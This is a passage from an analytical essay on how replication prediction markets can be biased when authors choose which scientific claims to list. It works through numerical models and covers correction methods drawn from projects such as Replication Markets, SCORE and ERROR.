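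The 54% is also a poor estimate of how many of the 41 claims would replicate, because a claim in the middle group had only a 2 in 17 chance of being tested. Correcting for this means counting each middle result 8.5 times. Both middle claims failed, so the corrected estimate is 14 out of 41, or 34%. If both had passed, the estimate would have been 31 out of 41, or 76%. Two random replications may be enough to keep traders honest, but they are far too few to estimate a pass rate. An organiser who wants both should move some replications from the ends to the middle.

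### How r changes what authors list

Authors face a different decision from traders, because they can keep a claim off the market altogether. Suppose listing is free and the organiser divides the author's gain and loss by r. The author then expects

r[q(R/r) − (1 − q)(L/r)] = qR − (1 − q)L

The listing threshold, L/(R + L), does not depend on r, so it is the same as under full resolution. With R = L = 1, the listed rate in the evenly spread field is still 75%. Random resolution makes the tested claims representative of the listed ones but does not reduce selective listing.

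Things change if the organiser does not scale the payoffs and listing brings a flat benefit B, which the author receives whether or not a test follows. Listing then pays when

B + r[qR − (1 − q)L] ≥ 0

and the threshold is

t = (L − B/r) / (R + L)

A listing cost c instead raises the threshold to (L + c/r)/(R + L). The table shows both cases for R = L = 1 in the evenly spread field.

| Chance of a test (r) | Threshold with B = 0.1 | Listed rate | Threshold with c = 0.1 | Listed rate |
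|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 72.5% | 0.55 | 77.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 70% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.75 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50% | 1 | Almost nothing listed |

When tests are rare, authors expect to lose little from failing and gain little from passing, so even a small flat benefit or cost of listing can decide whether they list. With a benefit of 0.1 and a 10% chance of a test, they list even their weakest claims, and the listed rate equals the base rate. With a cost of 0.1 instead, they list almost nothing.

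A journal's goodwill could be such a benefit. Overcoming Bias' *Replication Markets Team Seeks Journal Partners for Replication Trial*, an open letter from the market's organisers, proposed that journals tell authors they looked favourably on papers posted to a public archive for forecasting. But the journals would also have used the forecasts when deciding what to publish, so authors with weak papers could still have hurt their chances by posting them.

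A large flat benefit gives authors a reason to invent claims just to collect it. If B is above 0.1 in the last row, authors gain even by listing a claim that is certain to fail. The listed rate could then fall below the base rate.

The organiser may also be able to scale only part of the payoff. It can pay a bonus of R/r for each pass, but it has no control over how embarrassing a failure is. If L stays the same and listing is free, the threshold becomes

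t = rL / (R + rL)

With R = L = 1 and r = 0.1, this is 0.09, and the listed rate is 55%. Larger bonuses for rarer tests can therefore reduce selective listing, provided that failures do not also become more painful.

Authors who list claims to trade on them also respond to r. If r = 0.1 and payoffs aren't scaled, the expected profit on a claim with q = 0.9 falls from $37 to $3.70, which may not be worth the work of listing it.

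### Drawing from everything an author has produced

Holding back a weak claim protects an author only if unlisted claims never face a test. Suppose the organiser instead draws from everything the author has produced, and publishes the result whether or not the author had listed the claim. Each claim then has the same chance r of a test, and the same R or L follows. An author who lists a claim expects

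B − c + r[qR − (1 − q)L]

and an author who does not list it expects

r[qR − (1 − q)L]

The difference is B − c, which does not depend on q. The author does best by listing every claim if B exceeds c, and none otherwise. Either way, the author has no reason to hold back weak claims in particular.

For the author who listed only the four good findings out of ten, drawing from all ten lowers the expected pass rate from 80% to 50%. The draw has a 60% chance of picking a finding the author left out.

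This works only if R and L are the same for listed and unlisted claims. If listing has a cost, an author who earns a bonus only on listed claims still has more reason to list strong ones. An author who wants to trade will still look for mispriced claims.

The organiser also needs a full list of what each author has produced, including unpublished experiments. A funder could ask grant holders to register every experiment before it starts, and draw the random subset from that register. An author could still leave an experiment out, but would have to break the rule before knowing the result.

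### How Replication Markets planned its tests

Replication Markets, the forecasting team in SCORE, gave several figures for the share of claims that would be tested. The letter on Overcoming Bias said about one in ten, and a note added the same day said 5–10%. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* said that an independent team would randomly choose about 200 of 3,000 claims, or 7%. By 2020, Gordon and colleagues put the share at about 5%. Traders who cared only about relative prices could ignore these changes as long as every claim had the same chance of being tested.

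The market used play money but paid more than $100,000 in prizes to the most accurate of an expected 500 forecasters, or about $33 for each claim on the list. A fixed prize fund caps the organiser's costs however rare the tests are, though traders may bet on long shots if only the best scores earn a prize.

The team based each opening price on the original study's p-value to avoid paying traders for information everyone could already see. Team member Charles Twardy, writing as ctwardy in *Aschwanden's teaser subtitle*, told traders that this rule had been 60–70% accurate in the past. He also warned that the markets were noisy and that a price might reflect a single wild trade.

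Forecasters can sometimes be paid before replications are complete. The team used both a market and a survey for its early forecasts of SCORE's overall and field-level replication rates. It would divide the market's $4,320 prize fund once the replications were complete. The survey had $960 in prizes, and the team scored its answers against a stand-in for the true outcome, built from other forecasters' answers and corrected for their estimated errors. This method could reward forecasts on claims that nobody will ever test, but it depends on the other forecasters knowing something about the answer.

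### From a random draw to the claims teams could test

SCORE's replications did not remain a random sample. Teams began replications for 198 of about 1,500 eligible papers and finished them for 164. Tyner and colleagues say the project lost the random sampling when it matched papers to teams, since each paper needed a team able to replicate it.

Replicating mostly papers that are easy to test could bias the result in either direction. Suppose half of the eligible papers are easy to test, and 60% of those would replicate, compared with 40% of the hard ones. The true rate is 50%, but if four-fifths of the replications are on easy papers, about 56% will succeed.

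The unfinished replications add more uncertainty. Among the 164 finished papers, the replication rate was 49.3%. The rate for all 198 would have been 41% if the 34 unfinished ones had all failed, and 58% if they had all passed. The true rate is very unlikely to be at either extreme, but an organiser should report how many tests were abandoned and why.

Traders can profit from knowing which claims are feasible to test. Suppose an organiser announces that r is 0.1 for every claim and uses contracts that pay $10 without refunds, but claims from online experiments actually have a 20% chance of being tested and claims from ten-year follow-up studies have a 1% chance. A complete pair of contracts on an online experiment costs $1 and has a 20% chance of paying $10, so it returns $2 on average, even to a trader who knows nothing about whether the claim is true. The same pair on a ten-year study returns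 10 cents on average.

Refunding the bets on untested claims removes this easy profit, because a complete pair then always returns what it cost. But an hour spent studying an online experiment still earns 20 times as much as an hour spent on an equally mispriced ten-year study. Traders will therefore neglect claims that are hard to test, and the market will probably be more accurate on tested claims than on the rest.

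Authors can also exploit the fact that some claims are easier to test than others. Suppose half of the claims in the evenly spread field have a 20% chance of being tested and the other half have a 1% chance. With R = L = 1 and a flat benefit of 0.1, authors list all of the hard-to-test claims, but list the easier-to-test ones only if their probability of passing is above 0.25. About 55% of the listed claims would pass a test, but about 62% of the tested claims pass, because the weakest listed claims are mostly ones the organiser cannot easily test.

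The best protection is to check that each replication is feasible before listing any claims. Holzmeister and colleagues did this, and then completed all 26 replications selected by the market and the random draw. They left 15 detailed plans unused, but writing those took much less work than running 15 replications would have.

### What 37 replications can show

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checks the two teams' forecasts against 37 independent replications. That is 1.2% of the 3,000 claims, below the 5–10% that Replication Markets had announced.

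| Team | Correct forecasts, median (range) | AUC, median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 73% (68–76%) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) |
| repliCATS | 68% (59–78%) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both teams clearly did better. The gap between 73% and 68% is about two claims out of 37, so it is weak evidence about which method is better.

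Small numbers of tests make pass rates just as uncertain. If the true rate is p and the organiser tests n claims at random, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 50%, this gives:

| Claims tested | Margin of error | Cost at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | $200,000 |
| 37 | ±16 points | $370,000 |
| 100 | ±10 points | $1 million |
| 400 | ±5 points | $4 million |

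The margin of error depends mainly on how many claims the organiser tests and hardly at all on how many are listed. If 50% of the listed claims would replicate, 37 tests could easily show a rate anywhere from 34% to 66%. An organiser can therefore give traders a reason to be honest about 3,000 claims with only a few dozen replications, but needs several hundred to measure the replication rate of the listed claims to within 5 percentage points.

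## Setting the terms when authors still choose what to list

A random draw needs a full list of claims, and nobody outside a laboratory can list all of its unpublished claims. A market in unpublished claims therefore depends on authors to volunteer them, but the organiser can set the terms. In the running example, with R = L = 1 and a listing cost of 0.2, authors in the evenly spread field list the 400 claims above a threshold of 0.6. The listed rate is 80%, and the base rate is 50%.

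### Bets and bonds

Under Harry Crane's proposal, an author puts cash in escrow and states the odds at which anyone may bet against the paper. According to *Bets As Signals of Article Quality*, Crane thinks these offers could replace journals as a sign of quality. He also argues that a mistaken consensus can suppress a surprising result in a market, whereas an author can back such a result alone.

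The cost of the replication comes out of the pot. If the author and a challenger each put up $20,000 and the replication costs $10,000, the winner gains $10,000 and the loser loses $20,000. Although the odds are even, the author has to put the chance of a pass above 2/3 to expect a profit, and the challenger has to put it below 1/3. Unless the two disagree by that much, nobody tests the claim, so the pass rate in such a scheme describes only claims that somebody strongly doubted.

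Hanson's first objection is that an author can arrange for a friend to take the bet. The friend puts up $20,000, and whoever wins quietly returns the other's money. The public sees a large bet, but the author has risked little more than a share of the replication's cost. An organiser can make this harder by choosing the challenger at random, or by taking the other side of the bet and commissioning the replication. *The Solution to Science's Replication Crisis* (Knuteson, 2016) proposed a central exchange that holds both parties' money and keeps them anonymous. Anonymity makes collusion harder, but it also hides which authors were willing to bet.

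Hanson's point about wealth and risk aversion can matter a great deal. Suppose authors value money by its logarithm, so that a given loss hurts more the less they have. If we ignore the replication's cost, an author with $1 million would accept an even $10,000 bet with just over a 50% chance of winning, while one with $20,000 would need a 63% chance. A list built from such bets would contain too few claims from poorer authors, and only their strongest ones. As a partial remedy, Hanson suggests counting a paper as "good enough" for as long as anyone offers to bet on it at 19 to 1, so a doctoral student with a strong claim could look for a backer.

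A bond is simpler than a bet because nobody has to take the other side. Rieth, Piantadosi and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* that every published result carry a "nonreplication bounty", which the author would pay out of personal income if the result failed to replicate. The author would gain nothing if it did replicate. They expected this to make authors less eager to publish results they doubted.

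That may be good for a journal, but it makes selective listing stronger. If an author forfeits a bond D after a failure, the threshold becomes

t = (L + D + c) / (R + L + D)

| Bond D | Threshold | Claims listed | Listed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 400 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 267 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 200 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 133 | 93% |

The largest bond produces a very reliable list, but readers who use the rate among listed claims to estimate the field's base rate will overestimate it by 43 percentage points.

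Rieth and colleagues would let authors choose the size of the bond, which could be as low as $1. In principle, authors can then list weak claims with small bonds, and readers can use the size of the bond to tell weak claims from strong ones. But Rieth and colleagues also expect readers to ignore a result with a tiny bounty, so an author may prefer not to list it. And because the bounty rewards whoever shows that a result fails, it attracts replicators to the claims with the largest bonds, which are not typical of the list.

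### Submission fees

A fee can separate strong work from weak even though everyone pays the same amount. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, modelled a scientist who knows whether a paper is of high or low quality and chooses where to send it. A high-ranking journal is worth B to the scientist and accepts the two kinds of paper with probabilities Pₕ and Pₗ. A rejected paper goes to a low-ranking journal, which accepts everything and is worth b. If trying the high-ranking journal costs C, only high-quality papers go there when

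Pₕ(B − b) > C > Pₗ(B − b)

Suppose B = 10, b = 4, Pₕ = 0.6 and Pₗ = 0.2. If submission is free, scientists send everything to the high-ranking journal. A fee between 1.2 and 3.6 keeps only low-quality papers away, and a higher fee keeps all papers away. If the journal cannot tell high-quality papers from low-quality ones, Pₕ equals Pₗ and no fee can separate them.

Tiokhin and colleagues found two ways to get the same result without a fee. One is to penalize resubmission, which mainly affects low-quality papers because journals reject them more often. With the numbers above, a penalty of 2 is enough. The other is to let scientists submit each paper only once. Submitting to the high-ranking journal is then worth 6 for a high-quality paper and 2 for a low-quality one, compared with a guaranteed 4 elsewhere.

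Suppose acceptance now means passing a replication, and half of a field's claims are of each kind. The base rate is then 40%. If listing is free and failure carries no penalty, authors list everything and the listed rate is also 40%. A fee of 2 raises the listed rate to 60%. A journal would count that as a success, but an organiser who wants to measure the field would have a listed rate 20 percentage points above the base rate.

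An organiser who wants a representative list should therefore make listing easy, for example by writing the replication plans itself. Even when listing is free and takes no effort, though, the listed rate in the running example is still 75%, and traders may then face too many claims. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) describes how this happens to journals. More submissions overstretch the reviewers and make their judgements less accurate, which leads more authors to submit papers they would otherwise have sent elsewhere. A limit on listings per author would save traders time, but authors would list only their best claims.

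Fees also burden some laboratories more than others. Tiokhin and colleagues point out that a large laboratory can hand the paperwork to junior staff. If a listing costs a large laboratory 0.05 and a small one 0.2, their thresholds are about 0.53 and 0.6, so the large laboratory lists more claims, including weaker ones. Charging by ability to pay would help. Tiokhin and colleagues leave open whether submission costs benefit science overall, and warn that costs high enough to ensure honesty can leave everyone worse off.

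### The proposed journal trial

The Replication Markets team hoped to attract authors with journals' goodwill. It described its plan in an open letter on Overcoming Bias. By posting a paper to the public archive, an author would declare that they had submitted it to a participating journal, but they would not have to say which. The journal would tell the team when a qualifying paper arrived. The team would quickly reply with the estimated chance of replication, and the journal would later report whether it had published the paper.

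An author who expected a low forecast could submit the paper without posting it. The letter left open whether the archive would show authors' names. Hiding them would make a low forecast less embarrassing, but readers could no longer see who posted only some of their papers.

It is unclear whether the trial ever ran. The letter asked journals only for "an expression of substantial interest" to show DARPA, and other teams in the programme would have helped decide whether submitted papers could be replicated. The team later ran its main markets on 3,000 claims from published papers. A team member's notes in *Replication Markets* cover the project's prizes, funding and opening prices but do not mention a journal trial.

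*A New Mechanism to Alleviate the Crises of Confidence in Science* (Butera, Grossman and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar attempt by the *Journal of Public Economics*. For several accepted papers, the journal invited the authors to have their work replicated before publication and guaranteed that the result would not affect acceptance. The published account covers one replication, of a paper with the same first author as the account.

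Such a guarantee reduces what an author loses from a failure. If L falls from 1 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.33. But an author whose paper is already accepted also gains less from a success. If R falls to 0.2 as well, the threshold rises to 1 and almost nobody takes part. Covering the author's costs would then lower the threshold to 0.5.

### Listing before the results are in

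Authors who have to list a claim before running the study know less about how it will turn out. Suppose their private probabilities range evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 instead of from 0 to 1. With the threshold still at 0.6, they list 250 claims with an average chance of 65%, so the bias is 15 points instead of 30.

Research teams can post their own studies for free on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where others forecast the results. By mid-2026, it had 150 studies and about 76,000 predictions. The platform uses surveys instead of a market because, according to its *FAQ*, people in a market see each other's guesses, which could bias their own.

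The Social Science Prediction Platform's newsletters describe several other inducements. The platform offered prizes of up to $10,000 for outstanding use of forecasts in projects posted in the second half of 2024. Two foundations agreed to invite new grant holders to post their studies. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to post studies it has accepted based on their plans, before outcome data are available. These authors have the least reason to be selective, because publication doesn't depend on what they find.

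Early listing also lets readers see which studies never report a result, which they couldn't do if teams posted only finished studies. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 and had results for 66. Some of the other 34 are probably still running. If, for example, half of the 66 had found a positive effect, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

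Teams still choose which studies to post, and they have a reason to choose ones they think will surprise people, which may not be the ones they expect to succeed. In a testimonial for the Social Science Prediction Platform, Chris Blattman of the University of Chicago describes collecting forecasts for a ten-year follow-up of an anti-violence programme. Both the forecasts and the results differed from what the team expected, and the forecasts helped to show why the results mattered. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters overestimated effects on average, and selecting surprising studies could make forecasters look worse than they would on typical ones.

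An author can get round the rule by running a private pilot or looking at the data before listing. The platform records when it collected the forecasts and when it released them to the researchers, according to Katie Hoeberling, a manager at the Berkeley centre that runs it. Those dates cannot show when the researchers first saw their own data, so an organiser needs evidence from somebody else, such as the survey firm that will collect the data. Early listing also means a longer wait for results, and the organiser may spend money on forecasts for studies that nobody finishes.

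### Inviting replications before publication

Butera and colleagues propose that authors who already have a significant result write it up as a working paper and promise never to submit that paper to a journal. The authors then offer co-authorship of a second paper to researchers who will repeat the experiment in their own laboratories, at their own expense. Before any replication begins, the group registers the protocol and the names of the replicating teams, and the authors post the working paper with these details. The second paper goes to a journal and reports the original experiment and every registered replication. Authors can still decide whether to take part, but they can't drop a replication because it failed.

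Butera and colleagues tried this with an experiment on how people contribute to a shared fund when they are unsure what it is worth. The original study, at Georgia State University, had found that uncertainty made people cooperate more. Teams in France, the United States and Australia repeated it, and the overall effect did not replicate. Two of the three teams did find more cooperation when the fund had low value.

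They recommend the method mainly for surprising findings, where one replication can change a reader's mind. In the earlier example in which only 100 of 1,000 tested hypotheses were true, a significant result had a 64% chance of being true, and one failed replication should lower that to 27%.

In their model, authors compare the joint paper with publishing alone at once. If editors value replicated work moderately, confident authors seek replication and doubtful ones publish alone. A simplified version shows what moves the threshold. Let the joint paper be worth 1 if the finding replicates and φ if it fails, and let publishing alone be worth V. Authors take part when q + (1 − q)φ ≥ V, so

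t = (V − φ) / (1 − φ)

With V = 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 if editors reject all failed replications. If a failure is worth half as much as a success, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the listed rate in the evenly spread field falls from 80% to 60%. Journals can therefore reduce selective listing by publishing failed replications, without paying authors.

The main drawback is delay, which is worst for junior researchers who need publications before a tenure decision. Authors could also invite sympathetic laboratories, although naming the teams in advance lets readers judge whether they did. Because only a significant result starts the process, the register omits experiments with null results.

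### Listing a whole project or none of it

An organiser can accept only whole projects, so that authors cannot list their strong claims without the weak ones. The author whose four strong and six weak findings have an average chance of 0.5 would list nothing at a threshold of 0.6. If listing were free, the threshold would be 0.5 and the author would be just willing to list all ten.

Suppose each project in the evenly spread field has four claims whose chances are independent. With a threshold of 0.6, authors list about a quarter of the projects, and the listed rate is 68% instead of 80%. If listing is free, they list half, and the rate is 62% instead of 75%. With free listing, most of the remaining bias would disappear in larger projects. But if all the claims in a project have the same chance, the rule changes nothing, because authors would list either all of them or none anyway.

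Authors can evade the rule by splitting a project and listing only the strong part. The organiser therefore has to define a project by something that existed before the results, such as a grant or a registered protocol. Authors also submit fewer claims under the rule, and someone has to word all the minor ones. Testing one randomly chosen claim from each project would limit the cost of replications.

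### A register that shows what is missing

If a public register lists every claim and marks the unlisted ones, authors risk their reputations by holding claims back. Readers can also see how many claims there are in total. In the running example, they would see that authors had listed 400 of 1,000 claims and that 320 of the 400 had passed. The base rate for all 1,000 must then be between 32%, if all the unlisted claims would fail, and 92%, if they would all pass. That range is wide, but it shows that the 80% pass rate among listed claims can't be taken as the rate for the whole field.

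In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Readers could not have calculated that rate without the total.

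A register is useful only if its entries are specific. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) describes an attempt to build forecasting questions from other people's public registrations and study plans. Of 100 candidate records, 39 papers met the requirements for when the results became public and how much detail the registration gave. Authors who want to keep a claim off the market could therefore register it too vaguely for anyone to test. An organiser can prevent this by asking for the outcome measure, the comparison and the sample size at the start.

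A funder or university can look for experiments that authors left off the register by comparing it with grants, ethics approvals or laboratory bookings. Market operators without the authority to check these records have to trust authors to register every experiment.

### Letting other people list the claims

Once a claim is on a detailed register, anybody can list it, and the author's threshold matters only for claims nobody else lists. But other people also have motives for choosing which claims to list. Suppose authors list the 400 claims above 0.6 and critics add the 200 below 0.2. The listed rate is then 57%, close to the base rate only because the critics happened to add 200 claims. If they had added 100 claims at an average of 10%, the listed rate would have been 66%. The organiser should at least record who listed each claim, so readers can look at the groups separately.

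A 2026 dispute shows how third parties can select claims by choosing whose work to examine. In *The Coming Replication Revolution*, Pielke describes an anonymous audit that used AI tools to check 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. It reported 147 serious problems, though none that overturned a paper's core result outright. Zucman called it an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before a California vote on a wealth tax. Checking all 138 papers avoids picking only the weakest, but it cannot show whether other economists' papers have fewer problems.

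Checking a whole field is becoming affordable. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the share of errors AI systems catch in policy evaluation papers rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. The lowest cost of catching half of the errors fell by a factor of roughly 90 within a year. An organiser could use such tools to check every paper in a sampling frame for mistakes, but the tools cannot settle a bet on whether new data would give the same result.

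### When a test needs the author's consent

Some tests depend on material that only the author has. ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, pays reviewers to look for mistakes in highly cited psychology papers, and asks the authors for permission first. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reported in August 2024 that authors receive 250 Swiss francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. By then, authors had agreed for 17 of the 134 papers selected.

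Suppose a bad report would do the equivalent of 1,000 francs of damage to the author's reputation, and a good one brings nothing beyond the bonus. Ignoring the author's time, these payments make taking part worthwhile if the chance of a good report is at least 60%. If the damage would be 5,000 francs, the chance has to be at least 90%. A clean report probably has some value of its own. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* (2024) reports that Malte Elson, who leads the project, told reporters that authors could point to it as proof that someone had checked their work.

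The low response has other reasons besides fear of a bad report. Few authors answered the e-mails, some could no longer find their data, and others said they could not legally share it. Elson, Hussey and colleagues write in *ERЯOR* that one of the project's aims is to estimate how common errors are in the literature. Results from authors who agreed cannot establish that without some assumption about the rest. In *The ERROR project*, Elson acknowledges that many highly cited papers will go unchecked and reports that one of the first four reviews found a major error.

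The project does not let authors nominate their own papers, but they can still influence the choice. Its first volunteer, Jan Wessel, had been at college with Elson. In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, Wessel recalls discussing with Elson which paper would be most suitable. He says he wanted one he had written alone, so that no former student would suffer if it contained a serious error. This was considerate, but single-author papers may contain more or fewer mistakes than others.

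ERROR at least knows how many papers it selected, so readers can see how few authors took part. An organiser could do better by getting consent earlier. If a funder made later checks a condition of a grant, researchers would agree to them before knowing which of their results were weak. A market whose replications use new data needs less from authors and can often go ahead without their permission.

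### Scoring authors on everything they produce

With a complete register, an organiser can score authors on all their claims and count every unlisted claim as a failure. Holding a claim back then costs L, just as failing does, so the author has little to lose by listing it. The threshold becomes

t = c / (R + L)

In the running example this is 0.1. Authors list 900 of the 1,000 claims, and the listed rate is 55%. If listing is free, they list all 1,000.

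This is harsh on authors whose claims nobody can afford to test, so the organiser would have to exempt those claims, and someone other than the author should decide which ones qualify. It also gives authors more reason to leave work off the register. And because every new claim now risks counting as a failure, authors may avoid bold hypotheses altogether, which would raise the base rate by making the research less ambitious.

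An alternative is to reward authors for accurate forecasts of their own claims. The author states a probability x, and the organiser pays 0.25 minus the squared difference between x and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The author does best by stating x = q and then expects to receive

0.25 − q(1 − q) = (q − 0.5)²

This payoff is never negative, and a claim at 10% earns as much as one at 90%, so authors no longer have a reason to withhold a claim because it is weak. A listing cost would still keep out claims near 50%, as it would when authors profit from trading, unless the organiser covers it.

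The payment does not remove the embarrassment of a failed replication, which may matter more to an author than the money. Publishing each author's forecasts beside the results might help, because an author who gave a claim a 10% chance of replicating can then show that they expected it to fail.

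## Checking a market for selective listing and correcting its figures

Authors usually keep some choice over what they list, whatever terms the organiser sets, so anyone who takes over an existing market has to work out how well its results represent the field. Suppose, as in the running example, that authors listed 400 of the 1,000 claims in a register. The organiser has tried to replicate all 400, and 320 (80%) passed. Nobody has tested the other 600.

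### Why good calibration is not enough

Even if the market is well calibrated, with claims priced at 80% passing 80% of the time, its record would be the same whether all or none of the 600 unlisted claims would pass.

Selection can improve a market's accuracy score without any change in the traders' skill. If every price in the evenly spread field equalled the claim's true chance of passing, the average Brier score would be 0.167 for all 1,000 claims but 0.147 for the 400 listed ones. The listed claims are easier to forecast because most of them pass.

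The Center for Open Science splits the Brier score into calibration, uncertainty (which is highest when half of the claims pass) and resolution (how well forecasts separate the claims that pass from those that fail). Selection lowers both uncertainty and resolution here. Giving every listed claim an 80% chance would score 0.160, and the market's prices improve on that by only 8%. Across the whole field, the prices would improve by a third on giving every claim a 50% chance.

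### Comparing listed and unlisted claims on paper

The easiest check is to compare listed and unlisted claims on public features, such as p-values, sample sizes, fields and dates. Suppose half of the 1,000 original results have p-values below 0.01 and the rest have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. If authors listed 300 claims from the first group and 100 from the second, 75% of the listed claims would have p-values below 0.01, compared with 33% of the unlisted ones. With this many claims, a gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

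There may still be an innocent explanation, perhaps that researchers in fields with large samples are keener on prediction markets. Even in SCORE, where authors did not choose the claims, the mix of fields changed because some replications were not feasible. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers but 35% of those with finished replications, while political science fell from 14% to 9%. An organiser should therefore compare claims from the same field and year before suspecting the authors.

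Finding no difference between listed and unlisted claims is only weak evidence against selective listing, because the two groups could have the same recorded characteristics even if authors had held back every claim that failed in a private pilot.

The check is more informative if the organiser knows how often claims with such features usually pass. Suppose that in an earlier random sample from the field, 70% of claims with the stronger evidence passed, as did 30% of the others. Then 60% of the 400 listed claims should pass. The actual rate is 20 points higher, so either the authors knew something that p-values do not reflect or the listed claims had easier tests.

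Outside forecasters can provide a similar benchmark, as long as they don't know which claims are listed. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains group forecasts for 4,000 published claims, so collecting forecasts for several hundred unlisted claims is practical.

### Comparing authors' choices with other people's

If readers can list claims too, the organiser can compare how often their claims and the authors' claims pass. Suppose 80 of 100 claims listed by authors pass, and 50 of 100 listed by readers. The gap of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13, so it is probably not due to chance. But readers also choose which claims to list, and if they mostly list ones they doubt, the same gap could appear even if authors had listed theirs at random.

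A better comparison uses two claims from the same paper, one chosen by the author and one picked by somebody else using a fixed rule, so that both come from the same laboratory and year. Suppose the organiser tests one such pair from each of 60 papers. The two claims have the same result in 36 papers, only the author's choice passes in 18, and only the other claim passes in six. If the two kinds of claim were equally likely to pass, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time.

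Authors' claims might also do better because authors word them more cautiously, so one person should word both claims in each pair. This comparison leaves out any papers that authors kept off the market altogether.

An organiser can test whether authors use private knowledge to choose claims by paying a randomly chosen half of them to list. A payment of 0.6 per listing turns their cost of 0.2 into a gain of 0.4. In the evenly spread field, with R = L = 1, this lowers their threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 and their listed rate from 80% to 65%. If authors were not using private knowledge, the payment would bring in more claims of the same quality, and both groups would have the same listed rate. Replicating 100 listed claims from each group gives a margin of error of about 12 points on the difference, just small enough to detect a 15-point gap. Waiving the listing cost would be cheaper, but the expected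 gap would be only 5 points.

### Replicating a random sample of unlisted claims

The strongest check is to draw some unlisted claims at random and replicate them. Suppose the organiser tests 50 and 15 of them (30%) pass, compared with 80% of the listed claims. That gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The organiser still has to rule out differences in how the tests were run. Authors who list a claim may be more willing to share materials and advice than authors whose claims came up in a draw. Statistical power can also differ. Replicators often choose a sample size that would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported. But significant results tend to overstate the true effect, so the real chance is lower. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* gives an example in which only 77% of such replications succeed, although every study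 measures the same real effect. If the unlisted claims come from smaller studies, which tend to overstate effects more, their replications could fail more often for this reason alone.

To avoid these problems, the organiser can test some listed claims alongside the unlisted ones without telling the replicators which are which. It should also base sample sizes for both groups on the smallest effect worth detecting.

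If a gap remains after these precautions, the listed claims are unrepresentative. That doesn't show that authors meant to mislead anyone, since they may have listed the work they were proudest of. The organiser can correct the figures without knowing why they chose those claims.

### Bounds and the corrected estimate

The register alone puts the base rate between 32% and 92%. In general, if authors list a share s of the claims and a share p of those pass, the base rate lies between

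sp and sp + (1 − s)

The range is as wide as the unlisted share, here 60 percentage points, so replicating the listed claims more carefully will not narrow it. If an organiser assumes that unlisted claims are no more likely to replicate than listed ones, the upper limit falls to 80%. That assumption may be wrong if authors profit from trading, because they then also have a reason to list claims they expect to fail.

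The sample of 50 gives an actual estimate:

0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.50

Only the unlisted part has sampling error, because the organiser tested every listed claim. The margin is

1.96 × 0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.076

or about 8 points, so the base rate is probably between 42% and 58%. At $10,000 per replication, this costs $500,000. Testing 200 unlisted claims would reduce the margin to about 4 points but cost $2 million. Even a small sample helps: three passes out of ten would narrow the range to between about 36% and 71%.

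An organiser who has not yet tested anything should divide the replications between listed and unlisted claims. With 100 replications, the best split in this example is about 37 listed and 63 unlisted claims, which gives a margin of 8.5 points. Using all 100 on listed claims would measure the listed rate well but leave the base rate almost as uncertain as before.

Some of the sampled claims may be untestable. Suppose the organiser finishes only 40 of the 50 replications and 12 pass. The sample's pass rate would be 24% if the other ten all failed and 44% if they all passed, so the estimated base rate is between 46% and 58%, before allowing for sampling error.

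The estimate also covers only claims on the register. If authors had left another 200 claims off it, and the base rate for the 1,000 registered claims were 50%, the rate for all 1,200 could be anywhere from 42% to 58%.

### Weighting claims by their chance of being listed

Replicating unlisted claims is expensive, so an organiser may prefer to reweight the listed ones, as it would if claims had been drawn at random with unequal probabilities. If authors list a fifth of the claims of some type, each listed claim of that type counts five times.

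Weighting each field in SCORE's results by its share of the sampled papers moves the overall replication rate only from 49.3% to 49.8%. The change in the mix of fields therefore made little difference, but this reweighting can't rule out a bias towards easier studies within each field.

In the running example, the organiser could weight claims by the strength of the original evidence:

| Original p-value | Claims | Listed | Listed claims that pass | Weight |
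|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 500 | 300 | 255 (85%) | 1.67 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 500 | 100 | 65 (65%) | 5 |

The weighted estimate is (255 × 1.67 + 65 × 5) / 1,000, or 75%. Weighting removes only 5 of the 30 percentage points of bias.

Weighting failed because authors used private knowledge to pick the better claims in each row, so the listed claims were better than the unlisted ones they were weighted to represent. If authors had chosen without regard to quality within each row, about 70% of the listed claims in the first row and 30% in the second would have passed, and the weighted estimate would have been 50%. Weighting on more visible features helps only if those features reflect what the authors know. If authors never list claims below some private threshold, the list contains no such claims to weight more heavily.

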